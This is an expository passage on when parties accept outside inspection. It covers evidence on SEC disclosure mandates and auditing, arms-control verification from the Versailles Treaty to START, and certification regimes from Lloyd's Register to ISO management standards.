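The companies with the most new duties did best. To rule out causes unrelated to the law, Greenstone and colleagues compared each group with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which had been subject to all four duties since 1934. They also subtracted the return that a standard model predicted based on market movements and a few other known patterns in share prices, leaving what is called the abnormal return. For the 240 large companies that had not been filing, the abnormal return was between 11.5% and 22.1%, depending on the method. For the 738 that already filed reports, it was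 between 1.9% and 8.4%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Two further checks support this result. In the year after November 1965, when there was almost no news about the law, none of the groups had abnormal returns. Companies also had different deadlines, because their financial years ended in different months. In the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a company had complied, its shares gained about 3.5%, with no unusual movement in the weeks before or after.

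The larger estimate is less secure than the 3.5% because it depends on the model being right. Before the adjustments, the newly covered companies had beaten similar listed companies by only 7.8 percentage points, which could have been chance. Allen Ferrell, who studied the same law in 2004, found little difference between over-the-counter and listed companies. But he did not separate companies that had already been filing from those that had not, and most of his sample probably had.

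### Why the two findings can both hold

The two laws affected different companies. By 1934 most companies that saw a benefit in an audit already had one, and the 1934 act required one from some of the rest. The 1964 amendments covered companies that had given up a listing or a public offering, many of them to avoid disclosure, and required far more than an audit. Greenstone and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of disclosure on companies that had not chosen it, and warn that the effect on an average company could be larger or smaller.

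Managers may refuse disclosure that would raise their company's value by more than a tenth, because it can reduce what they take for themselves. In an invented example, a company could pay its shareholders 10 a year, but its managers divert 2 of that to themselves. Investors who want a 10% return will pay 80 for the shares. If a disclosure law makes diversion riskier and the managers cut it to 1, shareholders receive 9 a year and the shares rise to 90. That is a one-time gain of 12.5%, and afterwards the shares return 10% a year as before.

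The managers lost 1 a year from disclosure, so they had good reason to oppose it even though it helped the shareholders. In Jensen and Meckling's account, an owner accepts an audit because he is about to sell shares, and investors who distrust him will pay less for them. Managers of a company that sold its shares long ago and doesn't need more money don't have that incentive. Their shareholders could have demanded a listing, but insiders sometimes held most of the votes, and any shareholder who led a campaign would have paid for it while everyone else shared the benefit.

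For the same reason, a rise in share prices doesn't prove that society gained. If the managers valued the diverted money as much as the shareholders did, the law only moved it from one group to the other. If the managers had spent it on an office that was worth less to them than it cost, the law also prevented some waste. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was a transfer and how much was avoided waste.

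### Small companies that left the market

Greenstone and colleagues studied fairly large companies. Smaller ones faced a similar demand in 1999, when the Bulletin Board, a quotation system for over-the-counter shares, began to admit only companies that filed with the SEC. These companies could instead trade on a rival venue, the Pink Sheets. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017), the Pink Sheets did not require SEC registration, although companies above a certain size had to file wherever their shares traded.

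Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost of filing drove smaller companies off the Bulletin Board. Shares in the companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. Shares in companies that already filed also rose in price and became easier to trade, although the rule required nothing new of those companies. This supports the argument that one company's disclosure can benefit others. It might also mean that investors trusted the Bulletin Board more once the companies that didn't file had gone.

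Companies that left lost between 6% and 25% of their market value, according to Greenstone and colleagues' summary of the study. The average company in the study was worth only about $9 million, against $280 million for the newly covered companies of 1964. Much of the cost of reporting is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose reporting costs $200,000 a year and investors value a permanent cost at ten times its annual amount. Reporting then lowers a company's value by $2 million, which is 22% of a $9 million company but less than 1% of a $280 million one.

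The SEC went further in 2020. From September 2021, brokers could publicly quote prices only for companies that kept basic information up to date. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 over-the-counter securities whose issuers had not been disclosing information. About 800 issuers began to do so. The others lost their public quotes, and the share of their securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from roughly 90% to under 15%.

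When a company first signalled that it would comply, its shares beat the market by an average of 19.5% over three days. Companies that reported no revenue also gained, so good news in the accounts can't be the main explanation. Investors' relief that the shares would keep a public market probably explains some of the rise. Yet about three-quarters of the issuers stayed silent. Bartlett and Honigsberg point out that insiders decide whether to comply, and may not decide in the shareholders' interest.

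### The cost of Sarbanes-Oxley

In 1964 the president of the American Stock Exchange estimated that most of the newly covered companies would spend $1,500 to $3,000 a year on compliance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, was far more expensive. Section 404 required managers to assess the internal controls that keep a company's accounts accurate, and auditors to check that assessment. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 for companies worth more than $1 billion.

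Some companies responded by "going dark", or ceasing to report to the SEC while their shares continued to trade. American law lets a company do this if it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record. Brokers usually hold shares in their own or a depository's name, so a company with thousands of investors can qualify. In *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang (2008) attributed a jump in the number of companies going dark largely to Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the companies were struggling and wanted to save money. In others, insiders seemed to want less scrutiny, especially where outside shareholders had little protection. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced that they were going dark, as one would expect if investors suspected insiders of avoiding scrutiny.

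Regulators delayed section 404 for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders, and Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check in 2010. This gave companies a reason to stay below the limit. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies below it invested less and paid out more cash than comparable companies.

### Foreign companies that borrowed American rules

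Foreign companies were volunteering for SEC oversight while some American companies were trying to escape it. A foreign company that lists in New York as well as at home must file with the SEC and can face lawsuits in American courts. The law professor John Coffee argued in 1999 that this exposure to American law was part of the attraction. A company from a country with weak courts cannot easily make a credible promise to treat outside shareholders well, but it can bond itself by submitting to another country's legal system, which will punish it for breaking the promise.

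In *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004), Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz found that at the end of 1997, the ratio of market value to asset value was 16.5% higher for foreign companies with shares in the United States than for other companies from the same countries. It was 37% higher for those on the major exchanges, which have the strictest rules. They suggested that a controlling shareholder accepts American rules when the company has good uses for new money, because the growth is then worth more to him than what he could take from the company for himself. But companies with good prospects would also be valued more highly without a listing, so the listing probably didn't cause the whole difference.

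In 2005, the management scholar Jordan Siegel found that neither the SEC nor small shareholders had effectively enforced the law against foreign companies listed in the United States. In Mexico, some insiders exploited this and went unpunished. Other companies came through an economic downturn with a clean record and then had better access to outside finance for years. An American listing may have worked less through the threat of American courts than by giving honest companies a public test they could pass.

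Leaving was difficult until 2007, when the SEC made it much easier for foreign companies with little trading in the United States. In a later study, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that the companies that left were growing more slowly and needed less new capital than those that stayed. A company that needs less money from investors has less reason to accept inspection.

### Who may inspect a Chinese auditor

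Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors based abroad. Inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supports the audit opinion. China refused to allow these inspections for many years. Its officials said the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to investigate on Chinese soil. The PCAOB therefore could not inspect the auditors of companies such as Alibaba, which could still raise money in New York.

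The companies could not allow inspections on their own, because an auditor that handed over its papers without permission risked breaking Chinese law. The United States did not insist on inspections while investors were happy to buy the shares. That changed in 2020 after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

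China and the PCAOB agreed in August 2022 that the PCAOB could choose which audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, and that its inspectors could see complete working papers, with special procedures for viewing some sensitive data. The inspectors spent about two months in Hong Kong that autumn examining audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB announced in December that it had obtained full access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits it reviewed and in three of the four PwC audits.

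Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing the cost of listing and low trading volume there. Their departure may have made it easier for China to agree, since companies so close to the state were among the most likely to have sensitive records. China accepted inspection for companies that needed American investors, while some of the companies with the most to hide from a foreign government could raise money elsewhere.

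### What British companies revealed when they had a choice

A lender cannot learn from a compulsory audit whether the company would have chosen to have one. Britain gave many private companies that choice in 2004 by raising the annual turnover threshold for compulsory audits from £1 million to £5.6 million. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits Versus Mandatory Audits*, studied companies that had been required to have an audit the year before and could now choose. Credit ratings rose for the companies that kept their auditors and fell for those that dropped them.

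Suppose that 60 of 100 companies would buy an audit even if the law didn't require one, and that 2% of these will default on a loan. The other 40 would rather not have an audit, and 7% of them will default. If the law makes all 100 have audits, a lender can't tell the groups apart and expects 4% of the companies to default. If audits are optional, the lender can see which companies buy one and charge them less interest than the others.

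The higher ratings are more informative than the lower ones because companies that kept their auditors were getting the same check as before, so the improvement most likely came from what their choice revealed. A company that dropped its auditor both sent a bad signal and made its accounts less reliable, and either could have lowered its rating. The study covered private companies, whose owners often manage them and bear the consequences of a poor rating. In a company with scattered shareholders, managers may refuse an audit and leave the shareholders to bear the consequences, as managers of over-the-counter companies seem to have done with disclosure before 1964.

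### American reporting rules in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US public companies file reports twice a year instead of every quarter. Companies filed twice a year in the 1960s and have had to file quarterly since 1970. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the option would be open to every company that now files quarterly, whatever its size. The SEC hopes that lighter rules will persuade more private companies to go public. On 13 November it also proposed to reduce what companies disclose about executive pay, one of the subjects of the 1934 act.

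Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments on the reporting proposal, 99% of them opposed. Commenters are not a fair sample of investors, but professional bodies object too. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, and two advisers' organisations expect wider information gaps and higher costs. In *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, Persson (2026) warns that more reporting options would make companies' reports less standardised, which would weaken one of the original arguments for compulsion.

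The quarterly requirement was still in force in late November, when a group of Wharton professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of its plan and understated the harm. The change might affect fewer companies than either side expects. When Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies gave them up, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*. Analysts and lenders may keep demanding quarterly figures from American companies even if the SEC does not.

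## Arms control between rivals, 1919 to 1991

A company that opens its books can usually sue if someone misuses what they find, but a state that opens its military bases to a rival has no such protection. The officers who count its missiles this year may help to attack them later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

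Two rivals that build weapons at the same pace both spend money and end up roughly where they started, so they would do better to agree not to build. Either might cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this cannot fully explain why rivals fail to agree. If each side lets the other inspect wherever it likes, cheating becomes visible and neither has to trust the other.

They argue that states refuse inspection because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how soldiers guard it. A state that is keeping its promises may therefore still have good reason to turn inspectors away. In the unraveling argument, buyers treat silence as bad news because good sellers lose little by disclosing. Between rivals, refusing inspection is much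 weaker evidence of guilt, which the United States later failed to recognize in Iraq.

### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One may develop new weapons, and the other watches for them. I will call them the builder and the monitor.

The two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. The monitor either offers the builder a share or takes costly action, which could mean war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If the builder accepts the offer, it then decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone sees the new weapons and the builder can demand a larger share.

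Under a deal, the monitor offers a more generous share for as long as it sees no sign of arming. Without inspectors, it must rely on spies, satellites and other sources that need no help from the builder. Such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where:

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one
- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds
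- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has failed so far
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together gain from having a deal
- k is the cost of one attempt
- W is what the builder expects to get, over all future periods, once it has the new weapons
- V is what it expects to get if the monitor catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The builder gives up k now for a chance of getting W instead of V. The left side is what the builder risks by cheating. The monitor can offer a reward of at most S, and it withdraws the reward if the attempt succeeds or if it detects an attempt that has not succeeded.

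Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 1 and W − V = 6. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.34. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The two are equal when τ is about 0.31, so the deal holds if the monitor would detect at least 31% of failed attempts.

The required chance of detection depends heavily on the weapon. With the other numbers fixed, the monitor would need only a 9% chance of detection if the weapon mattered less, so that W − V were 4. It would need 97% if the builder could arm twice as fast, with λ = 0.2. Similarly, a limit of 100 nuclear warheads is easier to enforce than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance much less when both sides already have many.

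### How leaked secrets shrink the options

If the monitor's own sources are too weak, the builder can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and it would not have to be perfect.

Leaks change this. In the example, the thing in dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, over all periods. Suppose that without a deal the monitor expects 5.5 and the builder 3.5, which leaves the surplus of 1, and that W is 9.5. Then suppose inspectors learn enough that a conflict would give the monitor 5.9 and the builder 3.4. The monitor will no longer accept a deal that gives it less than 5.9, and the surplus falls to 0.7. The builder has less to lose by cheating, so the same formula now requires a detection chance of about 50%.

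A deal with inspectors must also meet a second condition:

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor expects from a conflict after inspecting, and V is what the builder expects without a deal, which is 3.5 here. Because the builder can always expel the inspectors and start arming openly, a deal must be worth at least V to the builder. It must also be worth at least M to the monitor. The total value to both sides is limited, so with these numbers M can be at most about 6.12.

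The invented cases below compare a builder that keeps few secrets near its weapons with one that keeps many.

| Builder and inspection | Detection chance | M | Detection needed | Deal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few secrets, thorough inspection | 60% | 5.9 | 50% | Yes |
| Many secrets, light inspection | 40% | 5.9 | 50% | No |
| Many secrets, thorough inspection | 60% | 6.2 | M is too high | No |

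If a state builds its weapons in secret, light inspection would miss too much cheating, but inspection thorough enough to catch it would expose too many of the state's secrets. An intermediate level won't work either if secrets leak quickly enough as inspection increases, even though both states would gain from a deal.

In the model, both states know all these values, which no real negotiator does. It also leaves out false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change the main results. Historians cannot measure M or W, so they have to test the theory against what officials believed about their chances of detecting cheating and the secrets they might lose.

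### Battleships, aircraft and armies

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's forces in 1919, and Allied officers supervised the disarmament on German soil. British and French officials thought the supervision worked. But Germany had to accept it because it had lost the war, and the victors were much less willing to let inspectors into their own countries.

The naval powers limited large warships without inspection. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the ships' size, total tonnage and guns. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and looked nothing like a cargo ship, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction and rivals had time to respond. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly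 too heavy, but the Admiralty expected to notice any large excess.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspectors to check such limits because it feared German rearmament. Britain objected, partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

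This evidence supports Coe and Vaynman well because the officials gave these reasons in private, but it does not explain why the powers wanted naval limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that states also use arms control to gain an advantage. The United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of large warships for every ten of their own. Germany and Japan cheated on their arms control commitments, and Japan left the naval treaties in the mid-1930s. Good monitoring could warn the other powers that a rival was rearming but could not keep the rival in the treaty.

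### Three inspections or seven

The first Soviet–American dispute over nuclear weapons was more about whether controls or disarmament should come first than about how much inspection there should be. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run all development and use of atomic energy. SIPRI's *Verification* explains that the two sides argued about how such controls would relate to eliminating the weapons.

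By 1951 the CIA was describing almost exactly the trade-off in the model. More thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its forces, but would also expose more American secrets. The agency thought the Soviet Union would gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. The Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had few military secrets to protect.

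The central problem in negotiations to ban nuclear tests was how to verify that no one was testing underground. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from abroad, but scientists in the early 1960s could not always distinguish the tremor of a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States and Britain so wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

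TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* traces the bargaining over how many visits to allow. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he believed was an American offer of two to four.

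According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had informally discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. In his reply to Khrushchev, Kennedy pointed out that even this was a large cut from the 12 to 20 the United States had previously wanted. The two sides met ten times in January 1963, and State Department records show that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations. By February the United States was asking for seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would still allow only two or three.

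The difference between three and seven visits could have mattered. Suppose 20 tremors a year looked suspicious, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would give them a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would give them 35%. If a deal needed a 31% chance of detection, as in the earlier example, seven visits would be enough but three would not. However, real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, and their equipment was improving. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

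On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on that meeting records that the American and British envoys saw no use in arguing and offered a ban without inspection on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments initialled a treaty ten days later and continued to test underground. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, they agreed that their existing monitoring systems were good enough for the other three environments.

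The treaty's scope fits the theory, since it covered only the tests that each side could monitor alone. The theory explains the failure to compromise less well. Fear of spying can explain why the Soviet Union wanted no inspectors, but it is harder to see what seven visits a year would have revealed that three would not.

### Opponents at home

Domestic politics offers another explanation. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher examines test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration and argues that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped debates at home in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. A treaty needs support from people with conflicting interests and ideas, who have to compromise over verification with one another as well as with the other country.

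American officials often said that verification had to be "adequate". In the 1970s this roughly meant that the United States could detect cheating on a militarily important scale in time to respond. But people who disagree about how much a small secret nuclear test matters will also disagree about whether a network of seismometers is adequate. Gallagher concludes that even the end of the Cold War did not settle how much and what kind of verification is appropriate.

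The record of the Kennedy years gives her argument some support. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted to resume testing because they thought the moratorium was delaying weapons development. No number of inspections would have met that objection. In 1962 Kennedy considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

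Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes mattered only because inspection was risky. If it had been safe, they argue, both governments could have accepted as much of it as their most suspicious factions wanted. This is a good answer to people who feared undetected cheating, but not to those who wanted to keep testing and found verification a convenient reason to oppose a ban.

Disputes over verification continued even as monitoring equipment improved. In July 1974, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it entered into force only in December 1990, after they agreed on stronger verification. The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017).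 The US Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, and doubts about verification were among the main objections.

### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, bombers and missile defences on both sides, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea too, because Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads.

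Eight years later, the two countries agreed to limit missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They relied on national technical means, which are satellites, seismometers and other monitoring that doesn't need the observed state's consent. Satellites could photograph a silo but could not count the missiles in a warehouse, so SALT I limited silos and submarine launchers rather than missiles. Chayes (2021) explains that satellites were adequate for monitoring because the nuclear systems of the time were large and fixed.

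Relying on national technical means still required each side to promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. This was a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors, since a satellite revealed little that the other side had not already seen.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change since 1964. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so a photograph of a rocket did not necessarily reveal its purpose. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its long-range missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centres. Satellites improved over the same few years, so SALT I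 alone cannot show which change mattered more.

### Missile silos and biological laboratories

Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian as well as military applications. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this matters to arms control in two ways. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is also in wide use across the armed forces and the economy, that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty. They graded 24 technologies on both points, and their predictions look like this:

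| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Missile silos: best prospects | Warships: agreement possible with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since the 1950s: worst prospects |

Biological laboratories are much harder to inspect than missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and have no ordinary civilian purpose. Scientists can use the same laboratory equipment to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the organisms are microscopic. Similar laboratories serve medicine, farming and industry, so inspectors would have to visit many sites and could learn commercial secrets at most of them.

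The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1991, even after that programme was exposed, the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite.

Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for their theory because its verification was so poor. That is a little generous to the theory, since they expected such problems to prevent any agreement. States will evidently sign a ban they cannot check, but it then gives them little assurance that others are complying.

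Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, many states without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but a nuclear plant usually stands apart from other military and industrial sites, so a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

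Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. By then satellites also served many military and commercial purposes, and American officials thought inspections would expose too much. The failures fit the theory, although relations between the two countries were also poor for much of this time. Vaynman and Volpe used written criteria to grade each technology, but they already knew which negotiations had succeeded, so the close fit across their cases is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

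### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites were not enough to verify the ban, because many of the missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide.

In the early 1980s the United States called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union thought the Americans wanted to study its weapons. As agreement became more likely, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Critics inside the government called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended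 giving up on-site inspections altogether.

One Soviet factory had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked similar from outside and had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. Opening every container would have shown American inspectors far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept. Engineers therefore developed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that could measure the second stage through the closed container. It was designed to reveal whether a missile was an SS-20 and very little else. In the model's terms, the scanner raised τ without raising M much. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

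The treaty gave each side the right to:

- check the other's initial declaration of its missiles and sites
- watch the destruction of missiles
- confirm that sites had closed
- make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end
- keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory.

These rights to inspect each other's bases lasted 13 years, after which both sides would go back to national technical means. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, records that the last of 654 SS-20s was destroyed in May, and that an American and a Soviet officer signed the inspection report together.

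Better methods, such as the scanner, can ease the trade-off, but Soviet politics had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the United States had asked only to station them at the gates.

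Coe and Vaynman reasonably describe this as a new judgement that the trade-off was mild, but the secrets had hardly changed. Civilian leaders had decided that secrecy was protecting the generals more than the country, so domestic politics helped determine what the Soviet government treated as a security risk.

Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing that upheaval inside a rival state can make agreement more likely by making its intentions less certain. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If new leaders in the rival state bring that down to 50%, a deal may be worth the risk, provided inspections are intrusive enough to catch cheating. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were studying how the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened President Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still unsure what Mikhail Gorbachev's government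 wanted.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. The two countries signed it in July 1991, limiting each to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules. Each country could count the other's silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, so START provided for 12 types of on-site inspection. In one type, inspectors chose a missile and looked at its front end to check the number of warheads, which the host country could cover to hide their design.

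## Certified technical and management standards, mainly since 1987

The Soviet and American governments sent their own officers to count each other's missiles, but most commercial buyers can't inspect every supplier themselves, so they often rely on certificates. An outside body examines a ship, a machine or a company, and anyone who deals with the owner can then use that body's judgement.

### Ships and boilers

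Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London often had to price cover for ships they had never seen. In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house, where these insurers met, founded a society that surveyed ships and printed the results for its subscribers. Its early registers graded each hull with a vowel, from A for the best to U for the worst, and the ship's equipment as good, middling or bad.

In the late 1790s the society began to grade ships largely by their age and where they were built, which favoured ships from the Thames. Shipowners wanted an outside judgement, but under rules they had helped to write. They thought the new grading unfair to older vessels in good repair, and in 1799 they started their own register. The two registers competed until both were short of money, and in 1834 they merged under a committee of merchants, shipowners and insurers.

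The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured steam boilers and sent its own engineers to inspect them. It paid for the damage if a boiler burst, so it had a strong reason to inspect carefully. But it protected only people near boilers whose owners had chosen to insure. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon wrote detailed rules for boilers. Other states wrote different rules, which made it harder for manufacturers to sell across state lines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers therefore drew up a common code, dated 1914.

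For a cylindrical boiler shell, the code set the highest permitted pressure, P, with a formula:

P = TtE / RF

where:

- T is the strength of the steel
- t is the thickness of the plate
- E is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of the plate
- R is the inside radius of the shell
- F is a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers.

A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate, steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and a seam 85% as strong as the plate has a pressure limit of about 156 pounds per square inch. An inspector could measure the boiler, look up the steelmaker's test results and do the same calculation. Two competent inspectors should reach the same answer, whatever they think of the factory that made the boiler.

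### Standards for a way of working

Unlike the boiler code, which is a product standard, a management standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. Military buyers developed the idea because checking finished goods one by one was slow and found faults late. In 1959 the US Defense Department told contractors to run quality programmes that its staff could examine. Britain published a civilian quality standard in 1979. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, based ISO 9001 on the British standard in 1987.

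ISO 9001 covers quality management. A company has to work out what its customers and the law require, decide how it will meet those requirements, and correct its methods when they fail. The standard doesn't set a level of product quality, so makers of cheap chairs and makers of expensive ones can both qualify if they reliably produce what their customers ordered.

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, applies the same approach to the environment. Delmas, in *The diffusion of environmental management standards*, lists its five requirements: an environmental policy, a plan, carrying out the plan, monitoring with correction where necessary, and review by top management. The company must commit to obeying environmental law, but the standard sets no limits on pollution. Two similar factories could both be certified even if one emitted ten times as much as the other, as long as both amounts were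 legal.

A certificate is therefore narrow in scope. For example, TÜV Rheinland (2025) certified, after an audit, that DIN, Germany's national standards body, meets the requirements of ISO 9001. The certificate covers how DIN manages the process by which experts agree on standards, not the quality of those standards.

### How a company gets a certificate

A company first writes down its procedures, trains its staff to use them and builds up records to show an auditor. It then hires a certifier, whose auditors read the documents and visit the site to see whether staff follow the procedures. An auditor might pick up a gauge on the factory floor, note its serial number and ask for the record of its last calibration. The auditor might then ask the operator what happens to parts measured with a gauge that turns out to be faulty. The company has to correct any serious failings the auditors find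 before it gets the certificate.

Certificates normally last three years. Auditors return for shorter surveillance visits, usually at least once a year, and do a fuller audit before renewal. Around 2000, an ISO 14001 certificate involved an initial audit and five surveillance visits over its three years. Delmas reports estimates that certification cost from under $50,000 for small firms to over $200,000 for larger ones, not counting any changes the company had to make to qualify.

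ISO writes the standards but doesn't certify anyone. A certifier can seek accreditation from another body, which confirms that the certifier works to international standards. Accreditors review a certifier's files and watch some of its audits. Accreditation is optional, and ISO notes that a certifier without it isn't necessarily disreputable.

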